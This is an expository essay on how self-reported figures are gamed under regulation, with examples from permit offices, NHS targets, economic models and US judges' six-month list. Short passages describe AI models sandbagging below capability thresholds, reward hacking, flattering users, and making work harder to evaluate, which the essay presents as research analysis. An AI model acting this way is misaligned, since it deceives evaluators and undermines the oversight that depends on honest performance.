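# How self-reported evaluation figures are gamed once regulators rely on them

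## Why a reported figure changes when others start to judge by it

Many institutions publish self-reported figures, which are numbers about their own performance. Courts report how many cases are overdue, hospitals how long patients wait, banks how much they could lose on a bad day, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) how their models scored on tests. An oversight body is anyone outside the institution who uses the figure to judge it, such as a regulator, a legislature or an inspectorate. Once an oversight body attaches consequences to a self-reported figure, the figure tends to change. Outsiders usually have trouble telling how much of the change reflects real performance and how much comes from changes in timing, counting, testing or selection. Economists and social scientists have written about this problem since at least the 1970s, mostly under the names of Goodhart's law and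 Campbell's law.

### Four ways to shrink a backlog

A hypothetical office that issues building permits receives and decides 3,000 applications a year. Every 31 December it counts the applications that have waited longer than six months. Last year there were 400, and nobody outside the office took much notice. Then the ministry announces that it will publish the count each January, much as the US federal courts publish a list of overdue motions, and that the director will have to answer for a high count. The next count is 240.

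The work may have improved, as the ministry wanted. Staff found a faster way to check drawings and decided 3,160 applications, and the extra 160 were all old ones.

It's also possible that the office still decided 3,000 applications, but that the director moved staff from new applications, work the ministry doesn't count, to old ones, which it does. In that case, the 160 applicants who had waited longest got their answer, but another 160, who would previously have had a quick decision, have now been waiting four or five months.

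The figure may instead have changed because the office counted differently. In this case, a clerk went through the old files, found 160 with a form missing, sent them back, and gave each a new start date when it was returned. No applicant got a decision sooner. The clerk may sincerely think this is the right way to count, since the office can't decide an incomplete application.

Finally, someone may have counted 400 and written down 240.

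The ministry sees the same number in every case. It would partly help if the office also had to publish the total number of undecided applications, old and recent together. An accurate total would fall by 160 if the work had improved and stay flat otherwise. But the ministry still couldn't tell moved effort from restarted clocks, because both would show 160 fewer old applications and 160 more recent ones, even though the 160 long-waiting people would have an answer only if effort had been moved. And if the ministry starts to judge the director by the total as well, the office has a reason to game that figure too.

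*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gives a similar list, drawn from real hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS). Bevan and Hood argued that when a hospital reports that it has met its targets, neither the government nor the public can tell which of four things has happened. All may be well. Unmeasured work may have suffered for the sake of measured work. Staff may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose. Or the hospital may have missed the target and hidden the miss with ambiguous or invented data.

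An accurate figure can accompany serious harm. Eye services in Bristol met a waiting-time target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. By one estimate, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Family doctors had a target of offering every patient an appointment within two working days. Many practices responded by refusing to book anything further ahead, and in one survey 30% of patients said they could not book three or more working days in advance.

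There is also no clear line between improving and only appearing to improve. *Exam results*, a page of notes on testing, gives Harvard testing expert Daniel Koretz's list of seven ways teachers may respond to high-stakes tests. The list runs from working more effectively to cheating. Reasonable people disagree about how much of what falls in between is teaching, such as giving more time to the subjects on the test and preparing pupils with old papers.

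One statistical analysis of English hospital trusts from 2002 to 2007 found no evidence that the emergency-department waiting target had harmful side effects, and suggested that, if anything, the target improved quality. *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments*, the protocol for a study of a similar target, doubts that such an analysis could have detected harmful effects. The analysis looked only at deaths and admissions, and hospitals probably game in different ways, so pooled data would show no single pattern. This objection seems right, but it doesn't establish how much gaming there was.

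### Proxies, thresholds and gaming

The count of old applications is a proxy for whether people get permits in reasonable time, which is harder to measure. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood call the assumption behind such proxies synecdoche, after the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. They explain that it often fails because most performance indicators are "tin openers rather than dials", a phrase they borrow. This means that a surprising value is a reason to investigate, but settles little by itself.

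A threshold is a value at which the consequences change, such as a pass mark or the six-month line in the permit office. Thresholds put pressure on institutions that fall just short and give those that meet them comfortably a reason to let performance slip, so results cluster near the threshold. An oversight body can try to prevent the slipping by basing next year's target on this year's result, but then a manager who does very well faces a harder target the next year. Bevan and Hood quote a saying that a wise Soviet factory director fulfilled the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Keeping the target fixed removes this reason to hold back, but gives managers who exceed it more room to let performance slip.

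Gaming means changing a reported figure without a matching change in what it should measure, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Some writers define it more narrowly, including Hood and Piotrowska, who note in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that the term has no single accepted definition. They distinguish gaming from outright lying, roughly as tax avoidance differs from tax evasion. Their classic example is a Soviet magazine cartoon, possibly apocryphal, of a factory that met its annual target for nails, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail, which was real and broke no rule. The wider definition is more useful to an oversight body because intentions are the hardest thing for it to observe, and a well-meant change in the count misleads it as much as a deceptive one.

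Whether shifting effort counts as gaming depends on what the figure was for. If the ministry cared only about the applicants who had waited longest, the permit office did what the ministry asked. If the ministry wanted faster permits in general, the office improved the figure without speeding up permits overall.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Central banks began to set targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. The money supply can be defined in several ways, depending on which deposits are included, and each country tended to choose the definition that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018) is a first-person account of the episode by the British economist Charles Goodhart, reposted on a blog. He writes that some breakdown was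 to be expected after an oil shock and a sharp rise in inflation, but the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the very measures that governments had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any statistical pattern people had noticed would "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, based on some limited observation and no deeper theory.

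A figure can be entirely correct and still lose its old connection with the rest of the economy. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank of England paper, examined equations that had predicted a broad measure of money, M3, quite well until 1971. That year a reform changed how banks competed, and they began to bid for large deposits and issue certificates of deposit in their own names. This made interest-bearing money more attractive to hold, and the old equations then kept predicting too little money.

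The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the popular version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her essay on the auditing of British universities. She was following Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), which had stated Goodhart's law in nearly the same words. The new wording applies to any measure, whereas the old one applied only to a statistical relationship that a government tries to exploit. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that people have stretched the law so far that its meaning may now be ambiguous, and adds that Campbell's law arguably came first.

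In the 1970s Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to tell whether social programmes succeed, proposed what he called "pessimistic laws". He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator itself, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it should be monitoring.

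Campbell described a case in Texarkana, in the southern United States, where schools hired contractors to give extra teaching to children who were behind. The schools paid the contractors according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. The scores stopped being evidence of what the children knew, and the children spent their lessons on a handful of test items. Campbell thought the same tests could be good indicators of achievement where teachers aimed at general competence. He also described an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led them to rush interviews and place people badly. Rating staff by the number of people placed was a better proxy, but it still led them to concentrate on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglect those who most needed help.

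Campbell supported the claim that the pressure to distort a figure comes from its use by comparing vote counts and census figures in Chicago. Voting had elaborate precautions and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census figures and were suspicious of the vote counts. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal, and this comparison is not a controlled test.

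The two laws therefore describe different failures. Under Goodhart's original law, a statistical relationship used for prediction breaks down once a government relies on it. Campbell's law concerns people under pressure, who may damage the number, the work, or both. In the permit office, the count of old applications might once have been a decent guide to how long an ordinary applicant waits. After the director moves staff to the oldest files, the count is still accurate but no longer a good guide, which is a Goodhart failure. If staff begin to send back good applications over trivial defects to restart the clock, applicants are worse off and the count is also misleading, which is what Campbell had in mind. A new proxy might fix the first problem for a while, but the second requires someone to watch how the office produces the number.

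Both failures make comparisons over time unreliable. Hood and Piotrowska distinguish the true value of a quantity from its reported value. Without a reason to misreport, the two will probably agree. Once a high or low number is rewarded, any change in the reported value mixes a real change with a response to the reward, so figures from before and after the reward was introduced are no longer comparable. If the reward was there from the start, the first figure may already be wrong, and comparisons fail whenever the reward gets stronger or weaker.

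The oversight body may not want to know that a figure has been manipulated. Goodhart notes that authorities who have set a target like to show that it has been met, and may not act on manipulation they see, so that they can claim success. The ministry that published the backlog, for example, would be pleased to announce a 40% fall.

### Why institutions measure themselves

Regulators rely on self-reported figures mainly because the institution holds the information. The permit office has the files, knows when each one arrived, and can count them in an afternoon. An outside inspector would need access, staff, and enough knowledge of permits to recognise a suspicious start date, every year and in every office. Bevan and Hood report that regular inspection visits in the English health service had uncovered gaming, but that by 2006 the plans for assessing hospitals leaned towards checking statistics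 against other statistics. The body that had taken over responsibility for data quality had no presence in hospitals.

Buyers of software depend on self-reporting for much the same reason. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses systems that help public bodies decide, for instance, which patients or defendants are at high risk. Many of those bodies lack the data and people to build their own system, so they buy one, and the performance figures typically come from the vendor. Those figures may be a poor guide. When outside researchers checked a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it missed 67% of the patients who had the condition while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. A vendor's figures can differ from outside results without any gaming, because a model can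 do well on the population it was developed for and badly on another.

Attaching consequences to figures also seems to improve services. Bevan and Hood, who are critical of targets, write that nobody would want to return to the health service as it was before them, when more than 20% of emergency patients spent over four hours in the department. An oversight body therefore has to judge how far it can trust the people who report. Some will volunteer their own failures and others will at least not hide them, but Bevan and Hood expect both groups to shrink as honest managers see others gain from gaming and find themselves worse off for being honest.

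In most of these cases the oversight body knows in which direction a figure is likely to be skewed, because the permit office wants a small backlog and the hospital a short wait. AI developers are unusual because they have reasons to want both high and low scores. A high capability figure, meaning a score for what an AI model can do, helps to sell the model when the test is about writing software. When the test is about something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, a high score can bring extra safeguards, reporting duties and delay. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) notes that regulatory frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, increasingly use capability thresholds to trigger additional scrutiny. That paper is about models that deliberately underperform to stay below such a threshold, and it isn't evidence that developers do anything similar. But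 the developer faces the same threshold, and it also decides how hard to push the model in the test. The skills being tested also overlap, since finding a flaw in a program is useful both for repairing it and for attacking it. A company might reasonably want customers to see that skill at full strength but have much less reason to search for its limits for a regulator.

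## A model of how much information a figure loses

The permit office could cut its count of old applications by moving staff or by restarting clocks, and economists have a model for each. With a few assumptions, the model for restarted clocks also gives a measure of how much less a regulator learns from a figure as the stakes rise.

### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an agent who has several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. In one of their examples, the agent is a teacher. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for test scores pays for only part of the job. The teacher enjoys some teaching of both kinds and would do it for a fixed wage. But if the two kinds compete for the same hours, they are substitutes: more effort on one makes effort on the other more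 burdensome.

Some invented numbers show how this works. An official in the permit office divides effort between speed, t₁, which the ministry measures, and care, t₂, which it doesn't. Each unit of either gives the official satisfaction worth 6, and the ministry adds a reward b for each unit of speed. The total cost of effort is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂, where the last term makes the two tasks compete. The official adds effort until another unit costs as much as it brings in:

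t₁ + ½t₂ = 6 + b  and  t₂ + ½t₁ = 6

With no reward, the official puts 4 units of effort into each task. With a reward of b = 3, effort on speed doubles to 8 and effort on care halves to 2. With b = 6, effort on speed reaches 12 and effort on care falls to zero. Total effort rises each time, and the official reports speed truthfully throughout.

Whether the ministry should want this depends on how much care is worth relative to speed. The reward of 3 raises the total value from 8 to 10 if a unit of care is worth the same as a unit of speed, but lowers it from 16 to 14 if care is worth three times as much. The break-even point is where care is worth twice as much as speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, in general, the employer should reward the measured task only if B₁ > B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of another unit of measured and unmeasured effort, C₁₂ is how much a unit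 of one raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is how much a unit of unmeasured effort raises its own marginal cost. In the example, C₁₂/C₂₂ is ½. So it can be best to pay nothing for a useful task even when it is measured with perfect accuracy. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative, and the case for rewarding the measured one is stronger.

In their most extreme result, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality would then make the builder put all their effort into finishing on time, so a fixed fee is best. This depends on the builder being otherwise indifferent between the two tasks. A builder who takes pride in the details would respond more gradually, like the official above.

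An employer can also split the job, giving one worker the easily measured tasks and strong rewards, and another the remaining tasks and a fixed wage. In the permit office, this would mean a separate team for new applications, whose staff the director couldn't borrow.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find some support for the model in how firms pay people. Fast-food chains typically gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit reward for sales or profit, while franchisees, who also owned the long-term value of the business, paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest. This evidence doesn't show how an institution reacts when a regulator starts to use its figures.

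Petkun (2021), in an appendix to *Nudges for Judges*, applies the same logic to US federal judges and the published list of overdue motions. Anyone can see how fast a judge works, but fairness is harder to observe because checking it generally takes an appeal, which is costly and can itself go wrong. A judge can hold a pre-trial conference, which tends to speed a case up, or allow more time for gathering evidence, which tends to make the procedure fairer. If promotion depends more heavily on speed, judges in the model put more effort into speed and less into fairness. Effort on fairness falls only if the two are substitutes, which seems right for extra time but less obvious for a conference that clears up what the parties disagree about. Petkun's court data show that judges respond to the list's dates, though this alone doesn't establish that fairness suffers.

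### A report that the institution can inflate

Restarting a clock changes the reported figure but not the work being measured. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies agents who differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can game the figure. An outsider sees a single number that mixes the two. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), by the same economists, uses a simple linear form of the model that also applies to a hospital and its regulator.

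The hospital has true quality q and reports r = q + m, where m is what gaming adds. Each point on the report is worth b to the hospital, so b represents the strength of the consequences. The hospital loses m²/(2g) by gaming, where g is the ease of gaming. Each further point loses it more than the last, as would happen if staff made the easy adjustments first and the later ones carried more risk of discovery. Ease is high for a hospital with a clever data department and few scruples, and low for one whose managers strongly object to gaming. One more point of gaming gains the hospital b and loses it m/g, so it stops when the two are equal, at m = b·g.

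Suppose first that g is 10 for every hospital and b is 1. Every report is then 10 points too high, and a regulator who knows this subtracts 10 and loses no information. A regulator who doesn't know g can still rank the hospitals correctly, but will misjudge how good they are. If b later rises to 2, every hospital will appear to improve by 10 points.

Rankings can fail when g differs between hospitals. Suppose one hospital has true quality 60 and g = 5, and another has true quality 55 and g = 15. With no consequences (b = 0), they report 60 and 55. At b = 1 they report 65 and 70, and at b = 2 they report 70 and 85. The regulator can't restore the correct order with a single correction, because it would need to know each hospital's g.

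Across many hospitals, if g is unrelated to q, the variance of the reports is Var(q) + b²Var(g). The share of it that reflects real differences in quality is

Var(q) / (Var(q) + b²Var(g)).

The table sets Var(q) = 100 and Var(g) = 25. These values are illustrative and don't come from real hospitals. The last column gives the regulator's best linear estimate of true quality for a hospital that reports 10 points above the average.

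| Strength of consequences, b | Variance from gaming | Variance of reports | Share reflecting quality | Estimated quality above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 125 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 400 | 500 | 0.2 | 2 |

Doubling the stakes quadruples the variance from gaming, so a figure that is fairly informative at moderate stakes can become nearly useless at high ones. The loss comes entirely from differences in how much institutions game, so a regulator could learn less from the figures when a few institutions game aggressively and the rest are honest than when all of them game to the same degree.

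The assumption that g is unrelated to q matters a lot. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive relation in school testing, where children from richer families tend to be both better prepared and better coached, and a negative one in online shopping, where sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. At b = 2 in the table, their formula gives a share of 0.75 instead of 0.5 if q and g have a correlation of 0.5, and a share of 0.25 if the correlation is −0.5. With the negative correlation, the regulator can learn nothing about quality from a high report at b = 4 (at least for a linear estimate), and above that point a high report is a sign of low quality. So a regulator should worry most where poor performers are also the most inclined to game their figures. That seems plausible for institutions that can't reach a target honestly, but we can't tell from the model whether it's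 true of any particular sector.

### How much weight to put on the figure

So far b has been fixed, but the regulator often sets it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* models a similar case. The party in the regulator's role gives each agent a grade equal to b times the report plus a constant, and wants the grade to match the agent's true quality. The weight b is therefore also the agent's reward for inflating the report.

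Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which Var(q) and Var(g) are both 1 and the two are unrelated. A naive regulator sets b = 1 because reports equal quality in data from before the grading started. The institutions then start gaming, and the average squared error of the grades in the model rises to 1, the same as if the regulator had ignored the reports and given everyone the average grade. A less naive regulator re-estimates the relationship between reports and quality and cuts the weight to 0.5. Gaming falls, the reports track quality more closely, and the next estimate is 0.8. Repeating this leads to a weight of about 0.68, where the estimate matches the weight already in use, and the error is about 0.32.

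The regulator can do better still with a weight of 0.59, which lowers the error to about 0.29. A small cut from 0.68 barely harms the regulator's use of the data, because 0.68 was the best weight for the data produced under it, but the cut noticeably reduces gaming. Most of the benefit in this example comes from allowing for gaming at all, and deliberately underweighting the figure adds little. Frankel and Kartik show that underweighting can add much more when good performers game least.

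Underweighting is also hard to sustain. Once the regulator settles on a weight of 0.59, the cleaner data would justify 0.74, so the regulator is always tempted to rely on the figure more. The regulator also can't control how other readers use the figure. *Muddled Information* shows that giving a figure to more observers can make it less informative for those who already had it. If investors and newspapers also judge hospitals by the published number, b rises whatever weight the regulator chooses.

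Frankel and Kartik treat gaming as pure waste and assume that the person setting the weight cares only about accuracy. A health ministry that wants shorter waits might reasonably accept a less informative figure in return for stronger pressure to reduce them, and Frankel and Kartik agree that their advice could then reverse. The straight-line reward also leaves out thresholds such as pass marks. They also point out that when a scale has a maximum, such as 100%, reports pile up there, so a figure can lose information even if everyone games equally well.

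### When silence is bad news

Everyone in these models has to report something. Where reporting is voluntary, a well-known argument holds that a regulator hardly needs to compel it. Grossman (1981) explains it with boxes of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The label may give the exact number, give a minimum or be left blank, but the seller may not lie. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer assumes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". For the same reason, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by giving the exact number.

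In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for what he calls games of persuasion, such as the one between a regulated firm and its regulator. Applied to test scores, the argument starts with a firm that scored 100, which publishes its score. The best score among the silent firms is then 99, and a firm with 99 publishes too, so that nobody assumes it scored lower. The same reasoning applies to each lower score in turn, until only the lowest scorer has nothing to gain from publishing.

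The argument holds only if outsiders can check what the firm publishes and also know that it has a result. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom's buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggests a model in which outsiders can't verify how many results there are, but doesn't pursue it.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's later earnings. If investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, managers with good news release it, and those with bad news stay silent because investors can't distinguish them from managers who have nothing to release. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same behavior with a product test that is sometimes inconclusive.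 A seller whose product did badly says nothing, and buyers can't rule out that the test was inconclusive.

Suppose there are 400 firms, with true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. A random 300 have run a test that reveals their score and the other 100 haven't, but the regulator can't tell which are which. In equilibrium, the 100 tested firms that scored below about 33 stay silent. They average about 17 and the untested firms average 50, so the regulator assumes that a silent firm scores about 33, the average of the two groups. A tested firm that scored 30 therefore does better by staying silent, while one that scored 40 does better by publishing. The regulator's estimate is right on average, but it overrates the low-scoring firms that stay silent and underrates the untested firms as a group. The regulator also learns nothing about individual scores at the bottom of the range, which are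 probably the ones it most wants to know.

This gets worse when a firm has several results to choose from. Milgrom shows that a seller who may present only a few of its results will choose the most favourable ones. A buyer who knows how many results there were can allow for this by assuming that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Without that number, the buyer can't correct for the selection properly, and picking the best of many runs can raise a score a good deal.

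### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Reward hacking means that an AI system scores well on its evaluation without doing what its designers wanted. In their model, the AI system is the agent, and the developer who trains it relies on an imperfect measure.

Wang and Huang's first proposition covers a task whose quality has N aspects, of which the evaluation covers only K. The system has a limited amount of effort to divide among them. It gives an evaluated aspect a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w and an unevaluated one only (1 − λ)w. Here w is the aspect's value to the developer, r is the evaluation's reward for it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the system's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the developer's aims. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts too little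 effort into the unevaluated aspects, whatever the training method. They acknowledge that this is a case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's result. The proposition follows mostly from the formula for the weights, and it doesn't establish how large the loss is, which is small if λ is close to zero.

With AI, a developer can often calculate r in advance because it can inspect the reward model, the program that scores the system's answers in training. If human raters can't tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one, a reward model trained on their ratings will give too much weight to user satisfaction. Wang and Huang's formula then predicts that the system will become more flattering and less accurate.

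Wang and Huang's second proposition concerns AI systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. Each tool adds at least one aspect of quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 55 aspects and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers at most 91% of the aspects with 10 tools and 10% with 100. They prove that coverage tends to zero as the number of tools grows, unless the evaluation budget grows at least as fast as the square of that number.

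The first proposition doesn't show that the distortion grows as coverage shrinks, so their further conclusion that reward hacking gets worse without limit doesn't follow. In their model, a system that faced no evaluation would divide its effort exactly as the developer wished, much like the builder on a fixed fee. Coverage also counts every aspect equally, though many of the 5,050 may hardly matter.

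Both propositions take the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an AI system would start to degrade the evaluation itself by producing work that is harder to assess. Just above that level, a more capable system might leave the developer worse off. They say they haven't proved this. Their partial argument is that extra effort on the task brings smaller and smaller returns as capability grows, until making the work harder to check brings a larger return. A full proof would have to show that this switch happens only once as capability grows, which they haven't done in general. They also assume that evaluation never gets easier as systems become more capable, which is doubtful, since a more capable system might explain its work more clearly or help to check it.

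## Deciding before the count: deadlines in courts

Courts are a good place to test these ideas because they record when each case arrived and when a judge decided it. Researchers can see how work shifts around the day of a count, and sometimes whether the rulings get worse. The stakes also differ between countries. US federal judges risk only embarrassment, Croatian judges risk disciplinary action, and Chinese judges could lose much of their pay.

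### The six-month list

The US Congress passed the Civil Justice Reform Act in 1990 to reduce the cost and delay of civil cases. On 31 March and 30 September each year, the courts' central administration counts how many civil motions (requests for a ruling) each federal trial judge has left undecided for more than six months, and how many of the judge's cases are more than three years old. It publishes both counts under the judge's name. Most of the research concerns motions for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide all or part of a case without a trial.

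The Act sets no penalty for appearing on this "six-month list", and federal judges have life tenure and fixed salaries. But judges seem to mind. One told researchers that no judge likes being on "this 'report of shame'".

*Adverse Publicity as a Means of Reducing Judicial Decision-Making Delay* (Geyh, 1993) describes how Congress arrived at these rules. Geyh had worked on the Act as counsel to a House subcommittee. The first bill called for quarterly reports of motions undecided after 30, 60 and 90 days, and so on. Judges opposed it, mainly because they thought it interfered with how they manage their cases. After talks with them, Senate staff produced a version with two reports a year and a single six-month threshold. A judge who misses the count under this compromise has no new deadline for half a year, whereas the first bill would have set another a month later. The judges' policy-making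 body still objected that "artificial deadlines" could harm the quality of their work, and that many delays have good reasons.

The judges also found the word "accountability" insulting, so Congress took it out, and the section's heading in the U.S. Code is still *Enhancement of judicial information dissemination*. But Alan Morrison, a public-interest lawyer, persuaded Congress to tighten the bill in one respect, by requiring the names of the delayed cases, because outsiders would otherwise have no way to check the numbers.

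The six months start 30 days after the lawyers file a motion, so a judge has about seven months before it can count as overdue. But a motion that becomes overdue in April stays off the list if the judge decides it by 30 September, so the real deadline depends on the filing date. *Take Down the List* (2018), Suja Thomas's Jotwell review of an early draft of research on the list, gives an example. A judge had 214 days, until 31 March 2012, to decide a motion filed on 29 August 2011. If the lawyers had filed it two days later, it would have missed the March count, and the judge would have had 397 days, until 30 September 2012.

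The list can therefore also understate the usual backlog even if every entry is correct. Suppose two of a judge's motions become overdue each month, and the judge clears them all in the last week of March and of September. The list always shows zero. Between counts, the number of overdue motions climbs from two at the end of April to ten at the end of August, and the average over the six month-ends from April to September is five. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *March 2025 Civil Justice Reform Act* (2025) calls its figures a "snapshot" and warns that caseloads change constantly.

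The courts also define and record what goes on the list. The head of the Administrative Office decides when a motion counts as "pending", and judges choose from a set of codes to explain each delay. The most common codes for the 9,645 overdue motions in March 2025 were a heavy caseload, awaiting materials, case complexity, and a decision already in draft.

*Colorado's federal trial judges keep backlogs steady, but data show discrepancies*, a Colorado Politics article, compared some entries for that date with the court files. One judge's list showed 15 overdue motions but left out three from a single case. The stated reason for delay on two motions in that case had been that the parties were filing extra briefs, but the file shows no order for any. Another judge's list gave the reason for a delay as his having passed the motion to a magistrate judge, but the file shows no record of this. The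 first judge said he takes no direct part in recording the data, so these may be clerical errors. The reporters could find the discrepancies only because they knew which cases were on the lists. Geyh noted that most readily available copies of the early reports left out the case names, so readers could not tell whether a judge with 25 overdue motions in two successive reports had the same 25 both times.

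### How much faster judges decide

De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman (2020), in *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability*, used records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017, from before and after the Act. They also hand-coded a sample of summary judgment motions filed in August and September 2011, almost 800 in the 2018 draft. Judges closed substantially more cases and decided more motions in the week before the count. Law Street Media's *The Two Days of the Year When Most Summary Judgment Orders are Filed* reports an analysis by Docket Alarm, a service that tracks court records, which found the spikes on the count dates themselves, 31 March and 30 September.

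The list reduced the average time to decide a motion by ten to thirty days, according to the published article (the draft had ten to forty). But motions for which the deadline was least pressing took longer. Of the motions that judges had failed to decide before the March count, about 20% stayed undecided until three weeks before the September count, according to the draft. This makes sense, since a judge already listed for a motion avoids no further embarrassment by deciding it in April instead of September.

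The draft found no effect from the three-year limit for whole cases, probably because judges already closed most cases within three years. That part of the list has since become hard to use as a measure of any judge's speed. Of the 89,136 cases on it in March 2025, the courts gave multidistrict litigation as a reason for delay in 78,627. In multidistrict litigation, a single judge handles a large group of related lawsuits together before trial, such as thousands of claims over one medical product.

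*Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance* (Petkun 2026) uses a much larger sample of motions and a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. The cutoffs are the filing dates, around 1 March and 30 August, at which the judge's deadline jumps by six months. Motions filed a few days apart should be similar on average, so if decision times also jump at the cutoff, the deadline is the likely cause. Petkun found that judges decided the most exposed matters about 14% faster than the least exposed ones. The effect was larger for younger, non-white and female judges.

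An appendix to an earlier version, *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), reports that judges took an average of 5.4 months to decide a motion and that the longer deadline added 0.7 to 0.8 months, or a little over three weeks. The main estimate uses about 90,000 motions filed within 39 days of a cutoff. It barely changes when Petkun drops the motions filed closest to the cutoff, which lawyers might have timed on purpose.

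Two of Petkun's checks gave his finding less support. In the first, he tested four false cutoffs, one or two months away from the real ones, where there should be no jump. Three showed no clear jump, but the fourth showed a smaller jump in the opposite direction. In the second, he used the date the case closed for motions with no recorded decision date. The estimates then ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 months, and most were statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results don't seem bad enough to undermine the main finding, particularly since the smaller study also found an effect in a different sample.

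The 14% compares two groups of motions under the list, so it doesn't measure how much time the list saves overall. Petkun estimates the overall saving at about 4%, which would be roughly a week on a 5.4-month average. This estimate relies on bunching, an excess of results just on the passing side of a threshold. Petkun used the motions with the longest deadlines to estimate how decision times would be spread without the pile-up before the deadline. He reasoned that a deadline more than a year away is much like having none. He acknowledges that the method needs a relatively strong assumption, that the list only affects decisions judges would have made fairly close to the deadline anyway.

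Both figures could overstate the gain if judges make room for urgent motions by putting off others. Suppose every motion would take 160 days without the list. If the list cuts the most exposed motions to 148 days and lengthens the least exposed to 172, the first group is 14% faster than the second, but the average is unchanged. De Figueiredo and colleagues found that some motions took longer, which suggests that this happens to some extent, but neither study shows how much.

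### Whether rushed rulings are worse

The 2018 draft reported two signs that haste affects the rulings. Appeals courts were 40% more likely to send back cases that judges had closed in the weeks of the count, and cases decided near the count were 18% more likely to favour defendants. The published article more cautiously describes the evidence of errors as "suggestive".

Caution seems right here, because judges choose which cases to decide in those weeks. A judge may put off a difficult case until the last week of March, and appeals courts would probably send back more of the difficult cases no matter when the judge decided them. Comparing cases by decision date therefore mixes the effect of haste with the effect of difficulty.

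Petkun's comparison largely avoids this problem, since lawyers, not judges, choose the filing date. In the appendix, he also found that appeals courts upheld rulings about 4 percentage points more often when the judge had the extra six months. That result is less solid than the one for speed. It disappears when Petkun uses only motions filed within a week of the cutoff, although that leaves far fewer rulings to compare. In some other versions of the analysis, it is only borderline. He also found that some of the time saved on motions was lost to later delays.

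The Docket Alarm figures look more reassuring. Judges granted 52% of the summary judgment motions they decided in September 2022 and denied 29%. Between the March count and September, they had granted 53% and denied 32%. Law Street Media concludes that the deadline doesn't appear to affect outcomes. But a hurried judge who wrongly grants one motion and wrongly denies another leaves both shares unchanged. The shares also combine motions by plaintiffs and defendants, so they could hide a shift towards one side.

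Petkun found that the longer deadline made no clear difference to how many motions judges granted or denied, but did affect how often their rulings survived an appeal. Similar shares of motions granted and denied therefore don't rule out more mistakes. The evidence that rushed rulings favour defendants is weaker and rests mainly on the 2018 draft.

### Is the list worth having?

De Figueiredo and colleagues think giving judges an incentive to work faster is probably a mistake. Their draft concluded that the list's drawbacks outweigh its benefits and that Congress should abolish it. Since Congress seemed unlikely to do so, they proposed also publishing other information, such as the average or median time a judge takes. An average sets no deadline, and a day saved on any motion improves it equally. But a judge could leave the hardest motions undecided for years without affecting the median.

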